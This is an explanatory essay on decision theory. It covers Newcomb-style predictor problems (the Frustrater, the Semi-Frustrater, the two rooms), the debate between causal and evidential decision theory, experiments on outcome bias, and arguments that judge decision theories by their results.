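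Schwarz answers that the agent doesn't control the later bet when she chooses the boxes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither confessed. A prisoner who confesses still makes the most of her own situation, because she can't choose for her partner. The agent should likewise treat her future choices as outside her present control. Spencer and Wells agree that it matters whether she makes one choice or two. If she could settle the boxes and the bet in a single decision, they would accept Ahmed's judgments about the case. The answer works, but it oddly implies that her best bet on the same prediction depends on whether she places it together with her choice of boxes or a minute later.

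Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents a harder case for the causalist. Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P. The first wins 10 if P is true and loses 1 if it is false. The second wins 1 if P is true and loses 10 if it is false. P is the proposition that the past causes her to take the second bet. If she takes the first bet, P is false and she loses 1. If she takes the second, P is true and she wins 1. Causal decision theory recommends the first bet, which she is certain to lose, because she can't affect the past and the first bet is better by 9 whether P is true or false.

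A causalist might point out that two cells of this table are impossible, since nobody could take the first bet and win 10, or take the second and lose 10. In Newcomb's problem, every cell is possible because the predictor can make mistakes. So it may be a mistake to hold P fixed when we ask what would have happened if Suzie had chosen differently, even though it is right to hold the contents of a box fixed. But then what the past would have been has to depend on what she does now, which most causalists don't want to accept.

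Ahmed denies that there is a fact about which option is objectively best, so he doesn't accept that taking both boxes is. In correspondence with Spencer and Wells, he suggested replacing actual value with the evidential expected value an option would have if the agent knew every fact about which her choice gives no evidence. These facts exclude the contents of the opaque box, so taking one box has the higher value.

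The substitute gives strange results elsewhere. In Spencer's case of the three boxes, the right-hand box holds 10 dollars, the middle one 9 and the left one nothing. Suppose the agent thinks she is very slightly intuitive, so that her choice of an outer box is slight evidence that it holds the 10 dollars. For that reason, the substitute leaves their location out of the calculation, and the middle box becomes objectively best even though the right-hand one holds more money. It is hard to see how a faint belief in her own intuition could change which box is best.

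### The Frustrater

So far Spencer and Wells have agreed with the causalist, but they also think causal expected value sometimes gives bad advice. Their main example reuses the three-way choice from the races.

An agent may take an envelope containing 40 dollars or one of two opaque boxes, which contain 100 between them. Yesterday a reliable predictor, the Frustrater, divided the 100 so as to defeat her:

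| | He expected A | He expected B | He expected the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Take box B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Her choice cannot change the contents, so the causal expected values of the two boxes must add up to 100, whatever she believes about the prediction. At least one box is therefore always worth 50 or more, which is more than the envelope's 40, so causal decision theory never recommends the envelope. If she thinks he is equally likely to have expected A and B, for example, each box is worth 50.

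Spencer and Wells think she ought to take it. If she takes A, he probably foresaw this and left A empty, and the same goes for B. They give an everyday version in which a commuter can drive home on one of two highways or take a ferry. Each day one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower. The commuter thinks other drivers reason much as she does, so she expects whichever highway she chooses to be crowded. Taking the ferry seems sensible.

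They assume that she can't choose at random. If she could toss a coin to choose between A and B, and the Frustrater couldn't foresee how it would land, she would get 50 on average however he had divided the money, which is more than the envelope contains. They suggest that he might detect people who try this and punish them severely.

An agent who takes the envelope can be confident that the Frustrater expected her to. If he did, he put 50 in each box. So as she takes the 40, she can be confident that either box would have given her 10 more. Unlike the bettor, she can name two better options, so she seems to violate the identifiable-alternative principle, as the one-boxer does.

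### The Semi-Frustrater

In another of their cases, the better option is even easier to identify. There are two boxes, one white and one black, and one of them contains 100 dollars. The agent points to a box with either hand, and she earns an extra 5 dollars if she uses her right. Again, a predictor has tried to put the money where she won't point, but he scanned only the half of her brain that controls her right hand. He is 90% reliable when she uses her right hand and only 50% reliable when she uses her left.

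| | White holds 100 | Black holds 100 | Chance of getting the 100, given this choice | Evidential expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | 105 | 5 | 10% | 15 |
| White, left hand | 100 | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| Black, right hand | 5 | 105 | 10% | 15 |
| Black, left hand | 0 | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Spencer and Wells think she ought to use her left hand. But if she points to the white box with her left hand, she knows that pointing to it with her right would have brought her 5 more, because the money was already in place. They therefore reject the identifiable-alternative principle, even though it supports their own choice in Newcomb's problem.

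In his paper on rational pluralism, Spencer then takes away the black box, so the agent must point to the white one and chooses only which hand to use. This is Newcomb's problem with 5 dollars in place of the 1,000, and Spencer thinks she should use her right hand. So she should use her left hand to point to the white box when the black box is available, and her right hand when it isn't. Causal and evidential expected value can't give both results, because each ranks two options the same way whatever else is available. Robert's theory can change its ranking when a ticket on B goes on sale, which looked like a fault in the racing example. People who share Spencer's judgments about both cases have to accept a similar change in ranking here.

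### Advice that survives being followed

Spencer and Wells want to explain why the 1,000 should decide Newcomb's problem when the 5 shouldn't decide the Semi-Frustrater. Their answer is a condition that they call stable access. A quantity, such as actual value or causal expected value, bears on what an agent rationally ought to do only if there is some option for which both of these hold:

- She is in a position to know that the option has the most of that quantity.
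- On the supposition that she chooses it, she is still in a position to know this.

The second requirement is needed because an agent can use a quantity to guide her choice only if she can know both which option she will choose and that this option has the most of that quantity. If she loses this knowledge as soon as she settles on the option, then either her choice will surprise her or she expects to choose an option that doesn't have the most of it.

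The bettor can't know which option has the highest actual value, so actual value doesn't bear on her choice. Expected value bears on it because she can know that keeping her money has the highest expected value, and because supposing that she keeps it doesn't change the horses' chances.

The agent in Newcomb's problem knows that taking both boxes has the highest actual value, though not how high that value is. When she supposes that she takes both, she thinks the opaque box is empty, but she still knows that taking both is better by 1,000, so her access to actual value is stable. Spencer and Wells therefore argue that she must take both, because an agent who can be guided by what is objectively best may not choose anything else.

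The agent who faces the Frustrater has no such guide. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that A holds the 100 and a 40% chance that B does. She can work out that A then has the highest causal expected value, 60. But if she supposes that she takes A, she should think that A is almost certainly empty, and likewise for B. If she supposes that she takes the envelope, both boxes look better than the envelope. So neither actual value nor causal expected value bears on her choice or can count against the envelope. The same is true of the Semi-Frustrater, where using the right hand is best only until she decides which box to point to with it.

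Spencer and Wells go further with a case in which an agent knows which option is best and still shouldn't choose it. Four boxes stand in a row. The two in the middle are transparent and hold 9 dollars each. One of the outer boxes holds 10 dollars and the other is empty. A reliable predictor put the 10 dollars at the far right if he expected her to choose either box on the left, and at the far left if he expected her to choose either box on the right. She believes that she will take the middle-left box, and she knows that the 10 dollars are at the far right. But if she decides to take the far-right box, she will have to conclude that the predictor expected this and put the money at the far left. Spencer and Wells think she should take one of the middle boxes.

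This seems right as long as she has to predict her own choice along with everything else. Still, the money doesn't move when she changes her mind. A causalist will say that if she really knows the 10 dollars are at the far right, she should take them. One could answer that she never knew this, because her belief rested on a prediction about herself that taking the money would falsify. But then the example no longer shows that knowing which option is best can be insufficient reason to choose it.

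An older approach also asks whether an option would still look best once chosen, but treats this as a merit of the option. Philosophers call an option ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected value on the supposition that the agent chooses it. On the theories that Spencer and Wells criticise, a ratifiable option always ranks above one that isn't. They reject this with a case adapted from Skyrms in which money lies under three shells, according to what a predictor expected:

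| | He expected J | He expected K | He expected L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell J | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shell K | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Shell L | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Only J is ratifiable. If she supposes that she takes K or L, the other one looks better by 1. But it would be absurd for an agent who is confident that she won't choose J to turn down 9 or 10 for a shell that is almost certainly empty. Spencer and Wells avoid this because stable access only determines which quantity she should consult and doesn't make an option any better.

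### Rational pluralism

If causal expected value doesn't bear on the choice between the envelope and the boxes, we need another reason to favour the envelope, and evidential expected value provides one. It is 40 for the envelope and close to 0 for each box. An agent can always be guided by evidential expected value, because it already accounts for what each choice would be evidence of. One could therefore use causal expected value whenever it is stable and evidential expected value otherwise.

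Spencer thinks this view is nearly right. His rule, which also covered the firefighter, is to choose by the usable quantity that best promotes actual value. He scores a quantity by how much actual value an agent can expect if she chooses an option that has the most of it. Under certain assumptions, he proves that causal expected value scores highest among quantities that depend only on her beliefs and desires. When causal expected value can't guide her, several quantities between it and evidential expected value may be candidates.

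To construct them, he imagines describing the world up to the moment of choice, including its laws and entire past, and then removing the past a slice at a time, starting with the most recent. The full description gives causal expected value, and an empty one gives evidential expected value. For the Frustrater, removing yesterday's prediction is the decisive step. The description then no longer fixes what is in the boxes, so each box is worth about 0, the envelope is worth 40, and choosing the envelope doesn't change this. In 15,000 randomly generated decision problems, Spencer found that the average score fell at every step. If causal expected value scores 1, three intermediate quantities scored 0.978, 0.969 and 0.965, and evidential expected value scored 0.964.

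The intermediate quantities matter in a more elaborate version of the Semi-Frustrater. The agent faces one of two assistants, and that assistant has tried to put the $100 where she won't point. One assistant is 90% reliable and the other 50%, whichever hand she uses. The day before, a very reliable chief predicted which hand she would use, and assigned the better assistant if he expected the right and the worse one if he expected the left. If the chief is perfect, the evidential expected values are still $15 for the right hand and $50 for the left. But the assistant is already in place when she chooses. The right hand is worth $15 and the left $10 against the better assistant, and $55 and $50 against the worse one. Using the left hand therefore lowers her expected payoff by $5 whichever assistant she faces, and is only a sign that she faces the worse one.

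Spencer thinks she should use her right hand. His theory agrees, because it removes history only until the assistant's prediction is gone, so the chief's assignment still counts. But he admits that if the assistants predict before the chief does, his theory recommends the left hand, and he isn't sure whether this is wrong. It would be surprising if the hand she should use depended on the order of two predictions that were both made before she had to choose. He calls the theory speculative and mentions that the facts could instead be ordered by how readily we would hold them fixed when we imagine a different choice.

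### Why a causalist might take a box

Spencer lists the philosopher James Joyce among those who still accept causal decision theory despite the Frustrater case. The simplest defence of the theory repeats the argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes. Whatever the agent does, A and B contain 100 dollars between them. If she is about to take the envelope, she should expect 50 in each box, so taking the envelope throws away 10. Spencer and Wells criticize the one-boxer for throwing away 1,000 dollars, so a causalist may fairly ask why they don't also object to throwing away 10.

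They would answer that her reason to switch to A disappears once she acts on it. The causalist can reply that it disappears only because switching is evidence that A contains less money, and that switching doesn't change what A contains. If the Frustrater expected her to take the envelope, A contains 50 dollars and still will when she opens it.

A more careful causalist doesn't act on her first calculation. Joyce (2012) discusses a case from Andy Egan in which you are deciding whether to shoot a despot. You may have a brain lesion that makes people more likely to shoot and also makes them miss. Shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −30 with it, and not shooting is worth 0. Shooting therefore has the higher causal expected value only if the chance that you have the lesion is below one quarter. If you start below that figure, the chance rises above it as you become inclined to shoot,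 and not shooting then has the higher expected value. As you become inclined not to shoot, the chance falls again. On one causalist view, you should keep deliberating until the two options have equal expected value, instead of shooting because your initial estimate was low.

Schwarz often assumes that an agent with no ratifiable option should be undecided, in a state she wouldn't give up for any of her options. Against the Frustrater, this might be an even balance between A and B. If he can foresee that she will be undecided but not which box she will end up taking, much as if she were tossing a coin he can't predict, then each box is worth 50, and so is the state of indecision. She then does well to ignore the envelope.

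If he can foresee which box she will take, remaining undecided is worth almost nothing, because she will almost certainly open an empty box. Taking either box or the envelope then looks better than remaining undecided. Giving the envelope some probability doesn't help. With a perfect predictor, a state in which she takes the envelope with probability $e$ is worth $40e$, which is less than the envelope's 40 unless $e$ is 1, when each box looks better than the envelope by 10. So no state of indecision is stable, and the causalist is left without stable advice for the version of the case in which taking a box looks most foolish. In a summary of his post on such problems, Schwarz says he isn't sure what to say about them.

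*The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* argues that, given minimal assumptions, a principle many people want to keep itself produces instability. The principle is a relative of Savage's and applies to events that the choice doesn't affect. If two options are equally rational on the supposition that such an event doesn't happen, we should rank them as we would on the supposition that it does. Orthodox causal decision theory satisfies this principle. Anyone who wants advice that always still holds once they decide to follow it may therefore have to give the principle up.

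### Two rooms

The dispute so far rests largely on people's judgments about the envelope. Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, tries to do without them. An agent must enter one of two rooms. In the first she gets 35 dollars. In the second she faces the Frustrater and can take an envelope containing 40 dollars.

If she knows that she always maximises causal expected value, she knows that in the second room she will take a box, and that it will almost certainly be empty. The second room is therefore worth about 0 to her, and she enters the first. This doesn't depend on a nearly perfect Frustrater. Suppose there is a 40% chance that A holds the 100, a 40% chance that B does, and a 20% chance that he split it evenly. If one box holds everything, she has a 20% chance of picking it. The second room is then worth

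$$0.4 \times 0.2 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 50 = 26,$$

which is still less than 35.

Her choice violates what Spencer calls the Guaranteed Principle. Suppose you know that a particular option in one decision would bring you a given sum, and that every option in another decision would bring you the same smaller sum. The principle says that a rational agent always prefers to face the first decision. Spencer reasons that extra options can't harm someone who will choose well. They can harm someone who expects to choose badly, so the principle covers only perfectly rational agents. He thinks the causalist's fault is that she would take a box in the other room. Given that she would, taking the 35 is prudent, and he doesn't blame her for it.

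Spencer's argument doesn't assume that it is always irrational to make a sequence of choices that leaves you worse off. In a variant of Ahmed's insurance case, an agent who follows causal decision theory can end up with a guaranteed loss of 15 when another sequence would have guaranteed her a gain of 25. Spencer thinks each of her choices may be rational, because her view about which sequence is better changes between choosing the boxes and betting, so the two stages are like the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. This explanation doesn't apply to the two rooms. If A and B are equally likely to hold the 100, she enters the first room even though, from both points of view, it has a causal expected value of only 35, compared with 50 for entering the second room and taking a box.

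She might escape if "enter the second room and take A" were a single option at the doors. Spencer denies that it is, because at the doors she can decide only which room to enter. A causalist could also deny that she will choose badly in the second room. On this view, the room is bad for her because the Frustrater has anticipated how rational people choose, and she is right both to stay out and to take a box if she is inside. But anyone who accepts this has to treat the opportunity to take a sure 40 as worth less than 35.

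Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, attributes the problem to a mismatch in how causalists usually value present and future acts. While the agent is still at the doors, she takes full account of what taking A would indicate about A's contents, but once she is in the second room she ignores it. Rothfus proposes a version of causal decision theory that removes the mismatch and satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in this case, but he shows that treating present and future acts alike isn't enough to satisfy it in every case. Even in this case, preferring the second room would help her only if she then took the envelope. If she went in and took a box, she would probably leave with nothing, whereas the ordinary causalist would have had 35.

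## Judging a decision, or a decision theory, by its results

Suppose the agent at the races keeps her money and A wins. She now has 9 less than if she had bet on A. Was keeping the money a mistake?

She could have had a better outcome, but her choice had the best prospect on her evidence. If expected value is the right standard, the choice was rational before the race and remains so afterwards. A rational choice can still come from poor reasoning. If she kept her money only because her horoscope told her to, she did what decision theory recommends but deserves no credit for it, like Feldman's drunken doctor with his free sample. Someone who bets on A because of a dream chooses and reasons poorly but gets the best outcome.

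### Outcome bias

People find it hard to keep these verdicts apart. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people can ignore a decision's outcome when they judge the decision. In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides that a man with chest pain should have a bypass operation. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Over all the matched cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 higher than those that turned out badly.

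Results can be good evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the chooser knew. Suppose one bettor in ten has a tip that is right 90% of the time, and the others are guessing. If you see a bettor win once, the chance that he has a tip rises from 10% to about 17%, and after five wins in a row to about 68%. But if you already know that he has no tip, you learn nothing more about how well he chose by seeing him win. Baron and Hershey therefore gave their subjects all the relevant information the chooser had.

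The third experiment most resembles the horse race. Forty people rated choices on a scale from −30 to 30. Each choice was between two gambles or between a gamble and a sure sum. They were to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled each gamble. In one set of cases, someone chooses between a sure $100 and an even chance of $200.

| Choice | Result of the gamble | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | Pays $200 | 3.0 |
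| Takes the gamble | Pays nothing | −8.9 |
| Takes the sure $100 | Would have paid nothing | 18.1 |
| Takes the sure $100 | Would have paid $200 | 12.4 |

In the last two rows, the chooser gets the same $100, but people thought less of the decision if the gamble would have paid more. At the races, one of the two bets is certain to win, so anyone who judges this way will mark the agent down whichever horse wins, and could do so even before the race.

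Outcomes also affect what people think of the decision-maker. In the fourth experiment, 29 people predicted how competent physicians would be in future, on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated physicians about 3.4 points higher after a good outcome, even though other staff had performed the procedures. This figure excludes anyone who thought the outcome should count.

In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportions in the other. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made more sense after a black card than after a red one, since a red card is evidence that the unknown deck has many red cards. Yet when the classmate had won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let him or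 her choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate had lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure. Ratings of the decision averaged 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Relative to the spread of the ratings, the difference was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. In the original study, the corresponding figures were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two designs are too different for a close comparison. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports the same kind of effect in four dilemmas about parents' decisions.

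Whether this is a bias depends on what people ought to be judging. Baron and Hershey assume that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality, and no experiment of this kind could prove that assumption. Moore would say that the physician acted wrongly if the man died and would have lived longer without the operation. But the instructions in the first experiment asked about the quality of the thinking, which was the same in both versions, so even Moore would have had no reason to rate it differently. The experiments show that people let the outcome affect their view of the reasoning, but not that Moore was mistaken about which acts are right.

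Asking people whether outcomes should count doesn't settle this either. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first subjects, and seven said outcomes should not count, though their ratings showed the bias. Aiyer and colleagues asked all their subjects, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they should take the outcome into account. The average answer was above 4, though some people may have been thinking of the outcomes that were possible beforehand. Only 44 answered 1 or 2, and even they gave successes higher ratings.

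### The argument from wealth

We can learn little about a decision theory from one result, but we might learn more from the results of many people who follow it. In Newcomb's problem, nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Evidential decision theorists cite this difference as an argument against causal decision theory, which recommends taking both.

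If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average 900,000 dollars and two-boxers 101,000. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that these averages are the evidential expected values of the two options. Anyone who says that the option with the higher average is the rational one is therefore assuming that evidential decision theory is correct. A better version of the argument is that one-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation for this is that they choose more rationally.

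Wells answers with a similar case in which this explanation is clearly wrong. An observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only that box every month and grows rich. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and earns a thousand a month. Blue is richer because of the colour of his eyes, and he gives up a thousand dollars each month by leaving the other box. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers tend to have a feature that he rewards and that two-boxers tend to lack.

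An evidentialist can reply that eye colour is a poor comparison. Blue already knows what colour his eyes are, so taking one box gives him no evidence that the million is there, and evidential decision theory tells him to take both. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box does give the agent that evidence. But this difference helps the evidentialist only if an act's being good news is a reason to do it, which is what the argument from wealth was supposed to establish.

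Wells accepts that wealth is sometimes relevant. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who pay lose $2,000. The difference reflects badly on the people who pay, because the coin gives everyone the same opportunities.

### A fair game that evidentialists lose

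Wells then adds a predictor to the coin toss. After the toss determines what is in the box, the predictor predicts whether you will pay for the box, then sets a light. If the box contains the cheque and he expects you to take the box for free, he turns the light on. If it contains the bill and he expects you to pay, he turns the light off. Otherwise he tosses another coin to set the light. You may look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

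The evidential expected values, if the predictor is perfect and we leave out the fee, are:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Light off | −3,667 | −4,000 |
| Light not seen | −2,000 | 1,000 |

If the light is on and you pay, he must have expected you to, and in that case he would have turned the light off if the box had contained the bill. So paying is a sure sign that the box contains the cheque, while taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill. If the light is off, taking the box for free is a sure sign that it contains the bill, while paying leaves a one-in-three chance of the cheque. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying whether the light is on or off.

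An evidentialist can foresee this. Before she looks, she wants to take the box for free, so she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist takes the box for free whether or not she sees the light, because paying can't change what is in it. She therefore has no reason to pay to avoid seeing the light, and she gains $1,000 on average. The coin gave both agents the same chances, so Wells thinks that in this case the evidentialist ends up poorer only because of her theory.

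The evidentialist might blame her trouble on being unable to commit herself in advance. If she could decide now to look and then take the box for free, her theory would recommend doing so. Wells replies that the causalist can't commit herself either, so this inability can't explain why the evidentialist does worse.

But causalists have used a similar excuse. In Ahmed's case, where a choice of boxes is followed by a bet, the causalist ends up worse off. Schwarz defends her by saying that she doesn't control the bet when she chooses the boxes. An evidentialist who can't control how she will react to the light seems entitled to say the same. That would excuse paying the fee, but it wouldn't explain why her later self is right to pay for a box she could have for free.

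### Testing acts or testing theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares theories using a thought experiment modelled on a drug trial. In a trial, we vary one thing and hold fixed whatever it doesn't affect. If we vary the agent's act in Newcomb's problem, we hold the prediction fixed, and taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 better off than taking one. If we vary the theory she follows, the prediction varies with it, and followers of a one-boxing theory get the $1 million.

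Greene defends testing decision theories by their results because it would be odd if being rational made an agent less successful. Wells counts the million as part of the agent's opportunities, since nothing she does at the time of choice can affect it. Greene thinks the million can be an effect of the agent's theory if she could have adopted that theory before the prediction. If the predictor made up his mind before the agent was born, Greene agrees that her theory had no influence on him, so the case doesn't test the theory.

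This doesn't vindicate evidential decision theory. If both boxes are transparent, an evidentialist takes both, and a reliable predictor who foresees this leaves the million out. Someone who would take only the million, even when they could see the thousand as well, would do better. A theory that advises against smoking also can't protect its followers from a gene that causes cancer. Greene finds no existing success-based theory entirely satisfactory.

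Greene requires that agents in a fair trial have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation, and that nobody rewards or punishes them for the theory they follow. If someone poisoned every patient who took a flu drug, the results wouldn't show that the drug was ineffective. Even under these conditions, Greene suspects that no theory does best in every case.

### A problem for any theory

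*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) supports this suspicion with a problem that can be constructed for any decision theory X. You may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and contains $2,000 if X doesn't.

| What X permits | In the opaque box | A follower of X gets | Someone else could get |
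|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | Nothing | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000 |

Whatever theory X permits, following X doesn't guarantee the best result, and some rival theory does better or at least risks less. The boxes would contain the same amounts whoever was choosing, so every agent has the same opportunity. The case requires only someone who can work out what X permits, not a predictor.

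One response is that the problem is unfair. But Greene's rule against problems that punish people for their decision theories doesn't obviously exclude this one, because the payoff depends only on which box you take. Skalse finds it hard to state a principle that would exclude it.

Another response is that followers of X and followers of its rival face different problems, even if they sit in front of the same boxes. Someone who knows she follows X can draw conclusions about the opaque box from her own choice, and someone who follows another theory can't. Skalse thinks this may be a satisfactory answer, but it would prevent us from comparing one-boxers with two-boxers who know which theory they follow.

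X may also give the right advice even though its followers end up with less. It isn't rational to buy a lottery ticket merely because it will win. Skalse notes that this comparison is imperfect, because the agent's information here logically determines what is in the box. Still, X might be right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers then get $1,000 and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But then followers of the rival theory seem right to take the opaque box, so what is rational would depend on which theory the agent already follows.

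If X is the rule to maximise expected value, the case also resembles the liar paradox. If the rule permits taking the opaque box, the box is empty and the rule shouldn't permit it. If the rule forbids taking the box, the box holds $2,000 and the rule shouldn't forbid it. An agent who works out all the consequences of the set-up therefore gets no consistent advice, but Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one choice.

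An agent who hasn't worked this out can still get an answer. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the opaque box holds $2,000, it is worth $800 to her and she should take the other box. If the contents depend on what X permits for someone with her beliefs, the opaque box then does hold $2,000. Like the bettor, she has missed the better box because she couldn't tell which one it was. But if she works out what her theory recommends, she learns which box is better and the recommendation changes.

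### What counts as winning?

A theory's failure in one specially built problem wouldn't matter much if the theory did well everywhere else. Pettigrew makes this point in *On choosing how to choose* (2023) about maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes. Suppose you choose first between 1 for sure and 3 if it rains tomorrow, and then between 1 for sure and 3 if it doesn't. Maximin recommends the sure thing both times, for a total of 2, although the two gambles together would bring 3 whatever the weather. But maximin might make up for this in other situations. To decide whether it does, we have to weigh good results in some situations against bad results in others, and for that we need a decision theory.

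Pettigrew suggests testing whether each theory would recommend itself. Savage's version of expected utility theory passes this test, while a well-known rival that allows for aversion to risk fails it. Failing seems to count against a theory, but Pettigrew admits that passing proves little, because a theory that permitted everything would also pass.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) criticise the advice to choose whichever decision theory wins. They argue that making "winning" precise doesn't help, because either a very wide range of beliefs and decisions will count as rational, or the goal will have nothing to do with what we ultimately care about unless we make substantial further assumptions. They conclude that we also need principles that don't rest on performance, such as the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no reason to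 favour one possibility. If the agent at the races knows nothing about either horse, her even chances must come from such a principle, since she has no past results to go by.

The races also show how much depends on what "winning" means. Suppose one person bets on all of a hundred races and another never bets.

| Measure of success | Bets every time | Never bets | Who wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total | −50 | 0 | The one who never bets |
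| Lowest possible total | −1,000 | 0 | The one who never bets |
| Highest possible total | 900 | 0 | The one who bets |
| Average number of races in which the choice turns out best | 50 | 0 | The one who bets |

Each measure of results corresponds to a rule for choosing: expected value, maximin, maximax, or maximising the chance of doing best. Someone who says that the policy with the best results is the rational one has already chosen one of these rules by choosing a measure.

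Always betting on the winner would do at least as well as either policy by all four measures. But the agent can't follow that policy without knowing who will win, and she can't learn that from someone else's success. Suppose 1,024 people bet on ten races, each with a different list of picks, so that together they cover every possible list. One of them is certain to back the winner every time and finish 90 ahead. The group as a whole loses 5,120, an average of 5 each. The richest person at the track is therefore sure to have bet on every race. An agent who never bets may wonder why she isn't as rich, but to match that person she would have had to pick the right list, and her chance of doing so was 1 in 1,024.
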